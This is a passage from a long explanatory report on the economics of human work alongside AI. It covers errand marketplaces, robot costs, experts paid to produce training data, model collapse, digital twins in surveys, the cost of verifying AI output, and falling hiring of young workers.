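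Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker, and more than a third of listings paid less than $10. The median listing had 29 applications, so the price depends on what other people would accept, as it did for Luna's painters. If several people nearby would collect a parcel for $25, the price will settle near $25 even if the errand saves the agent's principal $200.

The ratio overstates the competition because many of the people who sign up or apply may not turn up. Landes describes a $40 job to collect a parcel from a San Francisco post office that attracted 30 applicants and was still undone after two days. A worker with a record of finishing such jobs could probably ask for more than the others.

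There can be a local shortage of workers even when there is a large surplus worldwide. A total of 787,000 profiles in more than 100 countries is a poor guide to how many people live near a particular post office. If an agent needs to know tonight whether a remote pumping station has flooded, and only one registered person lives nearby, that person can bargain for most of what the answer is worth.

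More buyers would help everyone on the site, and their number could grow quickly because software is easy to copy, but so far it has not. YeckehZaare also searched two rival marketplaces in August and found no open listings on one and four on the other. RentAHuman's technical faults therefore probably do not fully explain its weak demand.

### The cost of an hour of robot work

If demand did grow, pay could rise only until a robot became cheaper. A robot's hourly cost is its purchase price divided by the hours it will work before it wears out, plus hourly spending on power, repairs and supervision.

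The robot maker 1X priced its household robot NEO at $20,000 when it opened orders in October 2025. The other figures in this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $20,000 over 6,000 hours (three years of full-time work) | $3.33 |
| Power | 0.5 kilowatts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $0.10 |
| Repairs | $3,000 for every 2,000 hours of work | $1.50 |
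| Supervision | One person at $24 an hour for eight robots | $3.00 |
| Total | | $7.93 |

If this robot worked as quickly and reliably as a person, nobody could charge more than about $8 an hour for the tasks it can do. The limit would be a little lower because the buyer also has to find and instruct the person.

Real robots may be slower and make more mistakes. Let C be the hourly cost, v the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's, n the number of tasks a person finishes in an hour, f the share of those tasks that the robot gets wrong, and k the cost of putting each failure right. The robot then matches an hour of human work at a cost of

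C/v + n × f × k

The first part is the cost of the robot's time, which doubles if the robot works at half speed. The second is the cost of its failures. The next table assumes ten tasks an hour and $5 to fix each failure, for example by having a person redo the task.

| Robot's speed | No failures | 1% fail | 10% fail | 30% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | $8 | $8 | $13 | $23 |
| Half | $16 | $16 | $21 | $31 |
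| A quarter | $32 | $32 | $37 | $47 |

If a robot works at half a person's speed and fails at one task in ten, a person could charge up to $21 an hour for the same work. The cost of each failure can matter more than how often the robot fails. If the robot handles antique glass and each failure costs $50, the person could charge up to $66 an hour, even though the robot's speed and failure rate are the same. People who handle fragile or dangerous things may therefore keep higher pay than people who sort laundry, even if a robot fails equally often at both.

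Supervision can undo the saving. A robot that needs its own $24-an-hour supervisor costs about $29 an hour, so the supervisor might as well do the job. But if someone abroad steers the robot for $4 an hour, it costs about $9 an hour, even with one operator per robot. 1X planned for its staff to guide NEO remotely through chores it had not learned. Remote control could lower pay for local physical work before robots can do the work on their own. It would leave some work for people, though that work might be in another country.

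The assumed working life is also uncertain. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. The forearm failed most often. These numbers come from the company itself and cover robots repeating one task at one station, so they provide little evidence of how the same robots would cope in a stranger's kitchen. If a $20,000 robot lasted only 1,250 hours, the purchase price alone would come to $16 an hour.

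### Rare tasks and frequent tasks

Rare tasks may stay human for longest, partly because a machine built for them would have few hours of work over which to spread its purchase price. Suppose a machine at the same price can do only one task, and there are 200 hours of that work each year. Over three years it would work 600 hours instead of 6,000, so the purchase price would come to $33 an hour and the total cost to about $38 an hour. A person who charges $25 an hour would therefore keep the work.

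Automation pays off sooner for frequent tasks, and it often takes something simpler than a robot. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that in RentAHuman's first week, an AI project offered $5 each for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". A fixed camera could not do that job, because the subject changes each time. If an agent instead wants repeated pictures of the same shelf, each one costs $5.90 at the same $5 rate plus an 18% fee. A camera that costs $150 plus $5 a month comes to $330 over three years, the price of 56 photographs, so it is cheaper if the agent needs a picture more often than about once every 20 days. A shop that expects many such requests could also publish its own pictures.

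The argument from rarity is weaker against a general-purpose robot. Such a machine could clear a drain in the morning and assemble a shelf in the afternoon, so it could stay busy without any single task filling its day. Rarity would then protect people's work only because an unfamiliar task makes the robot slower, more likely to fail or more dependent on a supervisor. Those disadvantages may shrink, since a company can copy what one robot has learned to all the others.

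People also have the advantage of often being nearby. Someone who lives next door to the pumping station can look at it in five minutes, while a robot might have to travel for an hour. Most people carry a camera, and they live almost everywhere, so robots would need to become very common before one was usually closer. But vehicles passing a place for other reasons could photograph it at almost no extra cost, so demand for people to make simple observations in busy places may end much earlier than demand for them to do repairs in remote ones.

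Rare, varied and scattered tasks seem likely to last longest, but they are a poor basis for a living. Someone who checks a pumping station once a month is paid for only that visit, however long the demand continues. The tasks that could fill a working week are the ones most worth automating. A marketplace can combine many small jobs into steady work, but the worker then spends more time travelling between them, and this also creates the busy route that a general-purpose robot would need to recover its cost.

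Some of the current work may also cause demand for the rest to end sooner. RentAHuman's founders say agents still need people for jobs such as recording household chores to train robots.

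## Human knowledge sold as training data

Robot developers pay people by the hour to film themselves folding laundry. A cleaner can sell another hour of folding next week, but a developer can keep the recordings, use them in every robot it builds, and stop buying once it has enough. AI developers now pay lawyers, doctors and mathematicians for lessons that can be reused in the same way, so these experts can earn income from teaching only while they have something new to teach.

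### What developers buy

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of existing writing. Developers then train it further on material they pay people to produce.

The simplest kind of training data people can sell is a demonstration. For example, an accountant writes a good answer to a question about depreciation, and a developer trains a model to write answers like it. The model learns the answer's content, layout, tone and order of steps.

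Comparisons are quicker to produce, because judging is easier than writing. The model writes two answers and a person picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, known as a reward model, to give each answer a score. The usual formula is

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will choose A. If A leads by two points, it predicts 88%. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. The model learns what people like, including things they could not have put into words, but it also learns their mistakes. If people tend to pick the more confident of two wrong answers, training will make the model sound more confident.

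Experts also write problems with grading rubrics. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes experts writing clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correcting its answer. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain. For a patient with chest pain, it might give two points for asking about blood thinners and subtract five for recommending a dangerous drug. The model attempts the problem many times, a grader (often another AI model) scores each attempt against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can also keep such problems out of training and use them as a test.

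Robots can learn from recordings of physical work, much as language models learn from demonstrations. A video of someone loading a dishwasher shows the order of the steps and how the plates move, but not how hard the hand grips. If a person steers the robot, the recording pairs each camera image with the movement the person chose, so the robot can learn directly what to do when it sees something similar. The remote operators 1X planned to use for unfamiliar chores could produce such recordings as a by-product.

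### The market in 2025 and 2026

Developers at first relied mainly on data labelling, with large numbers of people marking objects in pictures or sorting short texts. They now want data closer to professional work, such as legal reasoning and medical analysis, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The article names Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake AI as suppliers.

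Scale AI was the best known of these companies when Meta paid $15 billion for 49% of it in June 2025. HotNews.ro's *O firmă fondată de 3 studenți care au renunțat la facultate* reports that the deal worried some of Scale's customers and indirectly helped Mercor, a startup that had begun in recruitment and was adding lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to its network. Dagens PS reports that Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

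Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document that 茄子 reports at second hand. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* quotes a post by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, that gives a figure of $3 billion. That figure is one month's gross sales of $250 million multiplied by twelve, and it includes the money Mercor passes on to its experts, who receive about two-thirds of revenue.

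Pay depends heavily on expertise. The $400 rate in this table comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the other rates come from Dagens PS.

| Work | Hourly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's compilation of data from job sites |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's compilation of data from job sites |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
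| Finance experts | $60–180 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | Recruiters' advertisements, October 2026 |

Advertised rates can mislead. Dagens PS cites a firm that promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Even where the pay is good, there is little work per person signed up. Mercor says that it pays out more than $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour, and has over 100,000 experts in its network. These figures imply about 36,000 hours of work a day, which is 22 minutes per expert, or enough to employ about 4,500 people full time.

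Foody says that developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply, which would help to explain the high rates. Rates are also high because doctors have to give up other work to teach AI systems. One doctor told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly rate matched his medical salary, according to Dagens PS. What doctors can earn elsewhere therefore helps keep the rates up, and if AI lowered their earnings from patients, developers could pay them less for teaching too.

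This demand comes from few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's first-half revenue came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products run. One of its customers, Meta, suspended work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed by July. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. If experts remain its main direct cost, they would then receive a smaller share of each dollar of revenue.

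### Selling the same knowledge only once

Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) quotes a post in which Foody describes the new work as teaching an agent to do something once so that it can do it a million times. The lesson is valuable to the developer because of those repetitions, but the expert isn't paid for them.

Suppose a tax lawyer earns $30,000 for spending 200 hours writing problems and rubrics on a narrow subject. Without AI, the lawyer would have earned $150,000 a year from that subject for another ten years, which is worth about $1.16 million today at 5% interest. If nobody else knew the subject, the lawyer should refuse any offer below $1.16 million. But if 500 other lawyers know it, refusing won't protect that income, because one of them will take the $30,000 and the model will learn the subject anyway. The price therefore settles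 near an ordinary hourly rate, however much the developer gains.

The lawyer may be able to sell similar lessons to a rival developer, if the contract allows it. More developers mean more such sales, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to win Chinese developers as clients. Still, there are far fewer companies training leading models than clients a lawyer can advise over a career. A rival may also train its model on the answers of another model that has already learned the subject, instead of buying the lessons.

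Recordings that people sell to train robots have the same weakness. Once robots can do a chore well enough to be put to work, they record themselves doing it. A fleet of 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would produce 80,000 hours of recordings daily. The developer would then have little reason to pay people for more, except for recordings of chores the robots can't yet attempt or of homes unlike any they have worked in.

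### The Codifier's Curse

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give this problem a name, the Codifier's Curse, and build it into an economic model. In slightly simplified notation, the stock of recorded knowledge grows each year by

δ × (A + K) × R + β × T

Here A is public knowledge, K is the private data that firms hold, R is the human time spent on research, and δ is how productive that research is. T is the time experts spend using judgment that nobody has yet reduced to a measurable procedure, and β is the capture rate, or how efficiently computer systems record that judgment.

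The first half of the formula is deliberate research, while the second is a by-product of experts doing their jobs. A lawyer who corrects an AI system's draft contract produces both a better contract and an example of how to correct one. Experts earn a premium for handling cases the system has not seen, and each recorded solution leaves fewer of those cases. This can happen without the lawyer signing up with a data company, because an employer that logs the corrections gets the data from ordinary work. Catalini and colleagues compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would do better as a group by holding out but each gains by selling first.

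The formula leaves out duplication and expiry. Every hour of judgment adds the same amount to the stock, even if a hundred experts have already recorded the same lesson. In practice, the later recordings would be worth less, and demand would end sooner. Recorded knowledge also never goes out of date in the formula, although human skill in the same model can fade without practice. Demand would last longer where knowledge does expire.

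Some difficult training problems quickly stop being difficult for AI. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI. He designs problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest ChatGPT, and sees the answer half an hour later. This is one person's experience in a subject where AI has advanced especially fast.

Mercor's growth shows that overall demand has not run out, but it is weak evidence against the curse, because developers can finish with one subject and move on to another, and they may have many left. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations include a task covered by at least five public benchmark problems. Among healthcare practitioners, the figure is 12 of 89. Mercor sells such problems, and developers' private collections may cover many more occupations. In The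 San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025), Foody said that people would spend the next decade teaching machines. The market could last that long even if developers need each profession only briefly.

### Feedback without people

Developers also have reasons to buy less human labour for each thing they teach a model. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and an AI model uses it to compare answers. Experts can save labour in a similar way by writing a rubric that an AI model uses to grade answers. If a lawyer paid $150 an hour spent ten minutes grading each of 10,000 answers, the grading would cost $250,000. If the lawyer instead spent five hours writing a rubric for an AI grader, the lawyer's time would cost $750.

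This saves money only if the AI grader is competent enough in the subject to apply the rubric. If it makes the same error as the model it is grading, training will reinforce that error. Catalini and colleagues compare training on other AI systems' outputs to making photocopies of photocopies.

For some tasks, a computer can check the result without any judgment, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof in a formal language compiles. A model can attempt these tasks millions of times and learn from its successes. Developers extend the method by building simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an accounting system in which the books must balance. Some researchers think these simulations could replace human feedback in certain settings, 茄子 reports. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs them. People still help to build each simulation, but a model can keep practicing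 in it for as long as it has something to learn from it. The method works less well for tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where there is no test to check the result.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Model collapse is the best-known reason to doubt that synthetic data could replace human writing.

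In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse. Given a passage about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When each model is trained on text generated by the previous one, rare subjects disappear first. If one sentence in 1,000 is about an obscure subject and a model generates 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. The next model then has no examples of the subject in its training data and cannot reproduce it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every round of training, the damage was much smaller.

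Real developers would have no reason to throw away their human data. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping it limits the growth of error in linear regression, a simple statistical setting. When each generation's data replaces the last, the error after ten generations is ten times that of the first. When synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data, the second generation adds only a quarter of the first generation's error, the third adds a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original error.

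Later work has not fully settled the matter. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews the result for accumulated data but cites researchers who think accumulation only delays collapse, so developers may need fresh human data in every round. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing all human data causes collapse, but finds that keeping even 1% changes the outcome.

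Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet this definition and still be better than its predecessor, which is what a developer cares about. Checking the synthetic data also helps. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each round starts from the same base model and trains it on all the examples checked so far, including an initial verified set that people may have written.

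Model collapse gives developers a good reason to keep the human data they have, but only a weak reason to buy more, because the text that protects against collapse can be decades old. Demand would continue only if every round of training required new human data, or if the world changed in ways the old data didn't cover.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Local facts and people's wishes change. A model that learned last year which streets flood and what customers like will eventually be wrong about some of it, so the buyer has to buy again. People can therefore sell this kind of knowledge repeatedly, which may explain part of Mercor's plan to sell to ordinary companies, whose products and procedures keep changing.

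Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether AI could replace human survey respondents. According to its *Methodology* (2026), it gave each member of its survey panel a "digital twin", a simulated person with the same characteristics, and asked both the same questions. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports an average difference of 12 percentage points between the real and simulated results over nearly 300 questions. The twins did badly on current events. Only 3% of them said they had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of real adults. Between January and April, real approval of President Trump fell from 37% to 34%, while the simulated figure stayed at 46%, according to Pew's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026).

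Models seem to have trouble tracking changes in opinion, even past ones. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to predict how people in 72 countries had answered survey questions in two different years. Where opinion had moved noticeably, the predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from just one of those years in 80–87% of cases. Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9–15% of cases.

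But much of the error does not come from outdated data. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that people's answers to repeated questions were stable from year to year, so change could not explain the simulation's mistakes. One mistake was overestimating how much people know. The model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a certain subject, when the real figure was 56%. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins said that China gained more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. Better models might correct such errors without new interviews.

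Many opinions also change slowly. Saha and colleagues classed only 21% of their 10,360 pairs as strong or very strong shifts, though the surveys were often many years apart. A company that needs to know what people think about religion or the family can reuse old answers for a long time, but it needs frequent updates on topics like a president's approval or the price of electricity.

### Simulating individuals

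A more ambitious substitute is to interview someone once and simulate them from then on. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, personality tests and games with real money, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 answered questions on each person's behalf without seeing their own answers to those questions.

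| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulate from age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulate from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulate from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulations match people's answers on this survey almost as well as people repeat their own answers. But in the money games, the interviews and survey answers did not improve the predictions, and the simulations were about as accurate as assuming that everyone made the average choice. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of psychological experiments about fivefold. Some of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

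Digital twins did worse in a tougher test. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, covering subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for twins that knew only basic demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found, using personality tests, that a low average error can come from guessing what people are generally like.

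The two studies used different models, background material and questions, so it is hard to tell how much the technology has improved. But Park and colleagues found that their richer simulations agreed with the real person more often than with a generic one, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues had found. The survey firm Verasight, which has an interest in the answer, reports that larger models and more data did not help. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns describes Verasight's tests, in which twins came within about two points on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions.

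For now, companies still need real answers to new questions, but they don't need many. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins estimated a group's average answer about as well as a sample of ten real people would. A random sample of 1,000 is accurate to about three percentage points, whether it represents a city or a whole country. If companies ran 100 such surveys every month in a city of a million people and paid each respondent $3.33 for ten minutes, the average resident would make about $4 a year.

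A longer conversation doesn't add much either. Park and colleagues paid $60 for the two-hour interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. When they deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Companies that want to know about a particular customer can't rely on a sample of people, but they may not have to ask the customer. Purchases, searches and abandoned shopping baskets show what someone wants, and people add to this record whenever they shop or search. Park and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model can predict a person's later behaviour from a log of their everyday computer use. People already supply much of this information free when they use a product, and could charge for it only if they could withhold it.

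## Why checking AI output may stay scarce

Once a lawyer has taught a model to draft a lease, the developer has little reason to buy the same lesson again. But any lease the model drafts afterwards could contain a mistake, and whoever relies on it may want a person to read it first. Buyers could keep needing these checks, and would need more of them as AI does more work.

Catalini, Hui and Wu's economic model centers on verification, which means establishing that an output is correct and is what the buyer wanted. They expect verification to become the scarce resource as AI makes most work cheap to produce. Companies can run more AI agents by buying more chips, but the experienced people who verify the output take years to train and can only work so many hours a day.

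### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is

c_A = H / (C × (A + K))

where C is compute, and A and K again stand for public knowledge and firms' private data. H is the task's entropy, roughly how many uncertain things AI would have to measure to do the task well. Business strategy has high entropy and sorting invoices has low entropy. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have since 2024, the cost of automating a given task would fall by 60% a year even if knowledge stood still.

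The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t_fb / S

where w is the checker's hourly wage, t_fb is the feedback delay and S is the checker's experience. The feedback delay is the time it takes for the true result to become known. A programmer learns within milliseconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a startup was a good bet. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can foresee some results without waiting for them. It has no natural unit, but someone with an S of 4 needs half as long as someone with an S of 2.

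A firm uses AI for a task if c_A is lower than the wage of a person who could do it. It can afford to check the result if c_H is lower than its verification budget, B, the most it is willing to spend on the check. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions.

Catalini and colleagues also define a measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably check. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI is cheaper at 60, people can affordably check 50, and 35 tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, but AI does 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The gap understates the amount of unchecked work because people still do 15 of the checkable tasks themselves. They acknowledge this and use the gap only as a rough gauge. If AI became cheaper at all 100 tasks, the gap and the share of unchecked work would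 both be 50%.

### Four regimes of work

The two costs divide work into four regimes. The names in this table come from the model, and the examples illustrate them.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone: AI makes a picture for an advertisement and a person looks at it | Runaway risk zone: AI writes a huge program and nobody reads every line |
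| **A person is cheaper** | Artisan zone: a painter paints a shop's walls | Pure tacit zone: an investor chooses which startup to fund |

People can sell checking in the safe industrial zone and the work itself in the artisan and pure tacit zones. They sell nothing in the runaway risk zone, even though undetected mistakes there may do the most harm.

More compute lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of checking. The painter's work would move into the safe industrial zone, where someone might still earn money by inspecting the walls. It would still take years to find out whether an AI had chosen startups well, so the investor's work would move into the runaway risk zone, and the investor would lose that work without gaining a job checking the AI's choices.

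Checking an AI's answer doesn't always require understanding how the AI produced it. Catalini and colleagues point to protein structures and mathematical proofs, where confirming an answer is much easier than finding it. They use thalidomide as an example of the opposite problem, because chemists could make it before biologists could establish its long-term side effects.

Buyers may also not realize that they need the output checked. An AI-run investment fund could report steady profits for years while taking a hidden risk that eventually ruins it. A client who looks only at the monthly returns would see no reason to hire an expert to check the fund.

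### When a better expert costs more

Three invented cases show how the cost of verification works.

| Check | Hourly wage (w) | Feedback delay (t_fb) | Experience (S) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | $100 | 0.1 hours | 2 | $5 |
| Complex contract | $300 | 40 hours | 4 | $3,000 |
| Complex contract, better expert | $700 | 40 hours | 8 | $3,500 |

Suppose the buyer has $1,000 to spend on checking the contract. The first expert would cost three times that. A better expert has twice the experience, which cuts the effective delay from ten hours to five, but would cost less than the first only at a wage below $600 an hour. The better expert charges more than that.

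When few people can check AI-drafted work such as complex contracts, they can charge more, and some buyers may then use the drafts unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease", which occurs when experts' wages rise faster than their experience makes them more efficient.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest wage a buyer will pay:

w = B × S / t_fb

The contract's budget could support a wage of $100 an hour for the first expert and $200 for the better one. Both can earn more elsewhere, so neither would take this work. The invoice check has a budget of only $20 but could support a wage of $400 an hour. Many people can check an invoice, though, so competition would keep the wage near $100. To earn a high wage from checking, a person needs both a rare skill and a buyer with a large enough budget.

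How much a buyer will pay for checking depends on how much money the buyer loses from mistakes. Suppose one in 20 AI-drafted contracts contains an error that causes a $20,000 loss, and an expert catches every such error. Checking a contract is then worth $1,000 to a buyer who bears the whole loss, but only $500 if the buyer's customers bear half of it. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to keep their work where firms have to pay for failures or meet strict rules, as in health care, finance and defence.

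As AI improves, checking each contract is worth less. If only one contract in 200 contains the $20,000 error, a check is worth $100, even though the expert is as skilled and as scarce as before. Total spending on checks could still hold steady if the number of contracts grew tenfold. If the expert charges $3,000 per contract, the buyer might have them read only one in 30, which averages $100 per contract. This would catch mistakes the AI makes repeatedly but miss most of the rare ones.

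Better tools can create work for verifiers. If software cut the feedback delay for the contract from 40 hours to 10, the first expert's check would cost $750, and the buyer could afford it. But if the software later did the whole check, the expert would lose that work.

### How routine work trains future checkers

Much of an expert's ability to spot mistakes comes from years of routine work, often alongside more experienced colleagues. AI is taking over some of that routine work, so people who start their careers now may never learn to check it. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. In the simpler version of their model, experience changes each year by

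M + P − d × S

where M is the share of time people spend on routine work, P is the share they spend on deliberate practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Experience settles at (M + P) / d, the level at which new learning just replaces what people forget.

Suppose lawyers spend 40% of their time on routine work and none on deliberate practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, the same level as the first contract expert's. If AI takes over half of the routine work, their experience eventually falls to 2, and at the same wage the cost of the check rises from $3,000 to $6,000. Lawyers lose their existing experience gradually, so after five years it is still about 3.2 and the check costs about $3,700.

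Employers have a weak incentive to prevent this. In the past, a junior's routine work helped pay for their training. If AI does that work more cheaply, the employer has to pay for the training separately, and a rival may then hire the person it trained. Existing experts could gain for a while, because fewer newcomers would compete with them. Their higher wages would also lead more buyers to skip the check.

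Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. In the example, lawyers could return to an S of 4 by spending 20% of their time on exercises as good as real work, or 40% if the exercises taught only half as much. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this remedy, because AI can also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Formal study can't fill the whole gap either. The fuller version of the model multiplies study by practice, so someone who never practises gains no experience from studying.

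### Evidence from young workers

If AI is removing the work that trains juniors, employers should be hiring fewer young people in jobs where AI can do much of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers each month, and ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do.

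Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

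Several details fit the loss of junior work. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and is much less visible where they use it to assist their own work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the findings by the same economists, distinguishes knowledge learned from books from knowledge gained through practice. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on book knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice.

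Base pay, however, has changed little compared with employment. Catalini and colleagues expect wages to rise for experienced people who can check AI's work, but base pay shows little sign of this so far. The figures leave out bonuses and shares, so they could miss part of any increase.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. This could mean that something else is affecting graduate jobs, or that AI affects jobs because they rely on formal education. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

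### The rival explanation from remote work

The share of new hires who are at the start of their careers has fallen, but *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is too early to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often the ones people can do from home. The paper covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The fall is more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

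The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Remote work would also plausibly hurt beginners most, because they need more supervision than experienced workers and learn by watching senior colleagues, which is harder from home (The Irish Times, 2026).

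Other research suggests the same. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Federal Reserve researchers, the unemployment gap between young and older workers widened in 2020. It soon returned to normal in jobs that require physical presence, such as nursing, but never did in jobs that people can do remotely. The researchers estimate that remote work could explain up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent negative effect of exposure to AI.

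Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation, partly with remote-work data that Lambert and Schindler gave them, and the gap remained. They add that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so the later decline is more than a correction of pandemic-era changes. Their data also run further into 2026, and the gap has kept widening. The early start of the decline still counts somewhat against the view that AI caused all of it. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain, also beginning in 2022.

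Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks with written instructions and digital results, which made them easier to automate later.

Whether the cause is mostly remote work or mostly AI, fewer people gain the experience they would need to check AI output later. If it is mostly remote work, employers could bring juniors back to the office, and further progress in AI need not make the problem worse. But better models would take over more of the work that juniors learn from if AI is mostly responsible.

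### Review at a company that doubled its output

Software is a good place to see what happens when AI increases the amount of work to check, because submissions and reviews are recorded. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave its developers AI coding tools without spending limits.

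Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, but review did not keep up. By then the company attributed about 90% of the pull requests to AI.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 |
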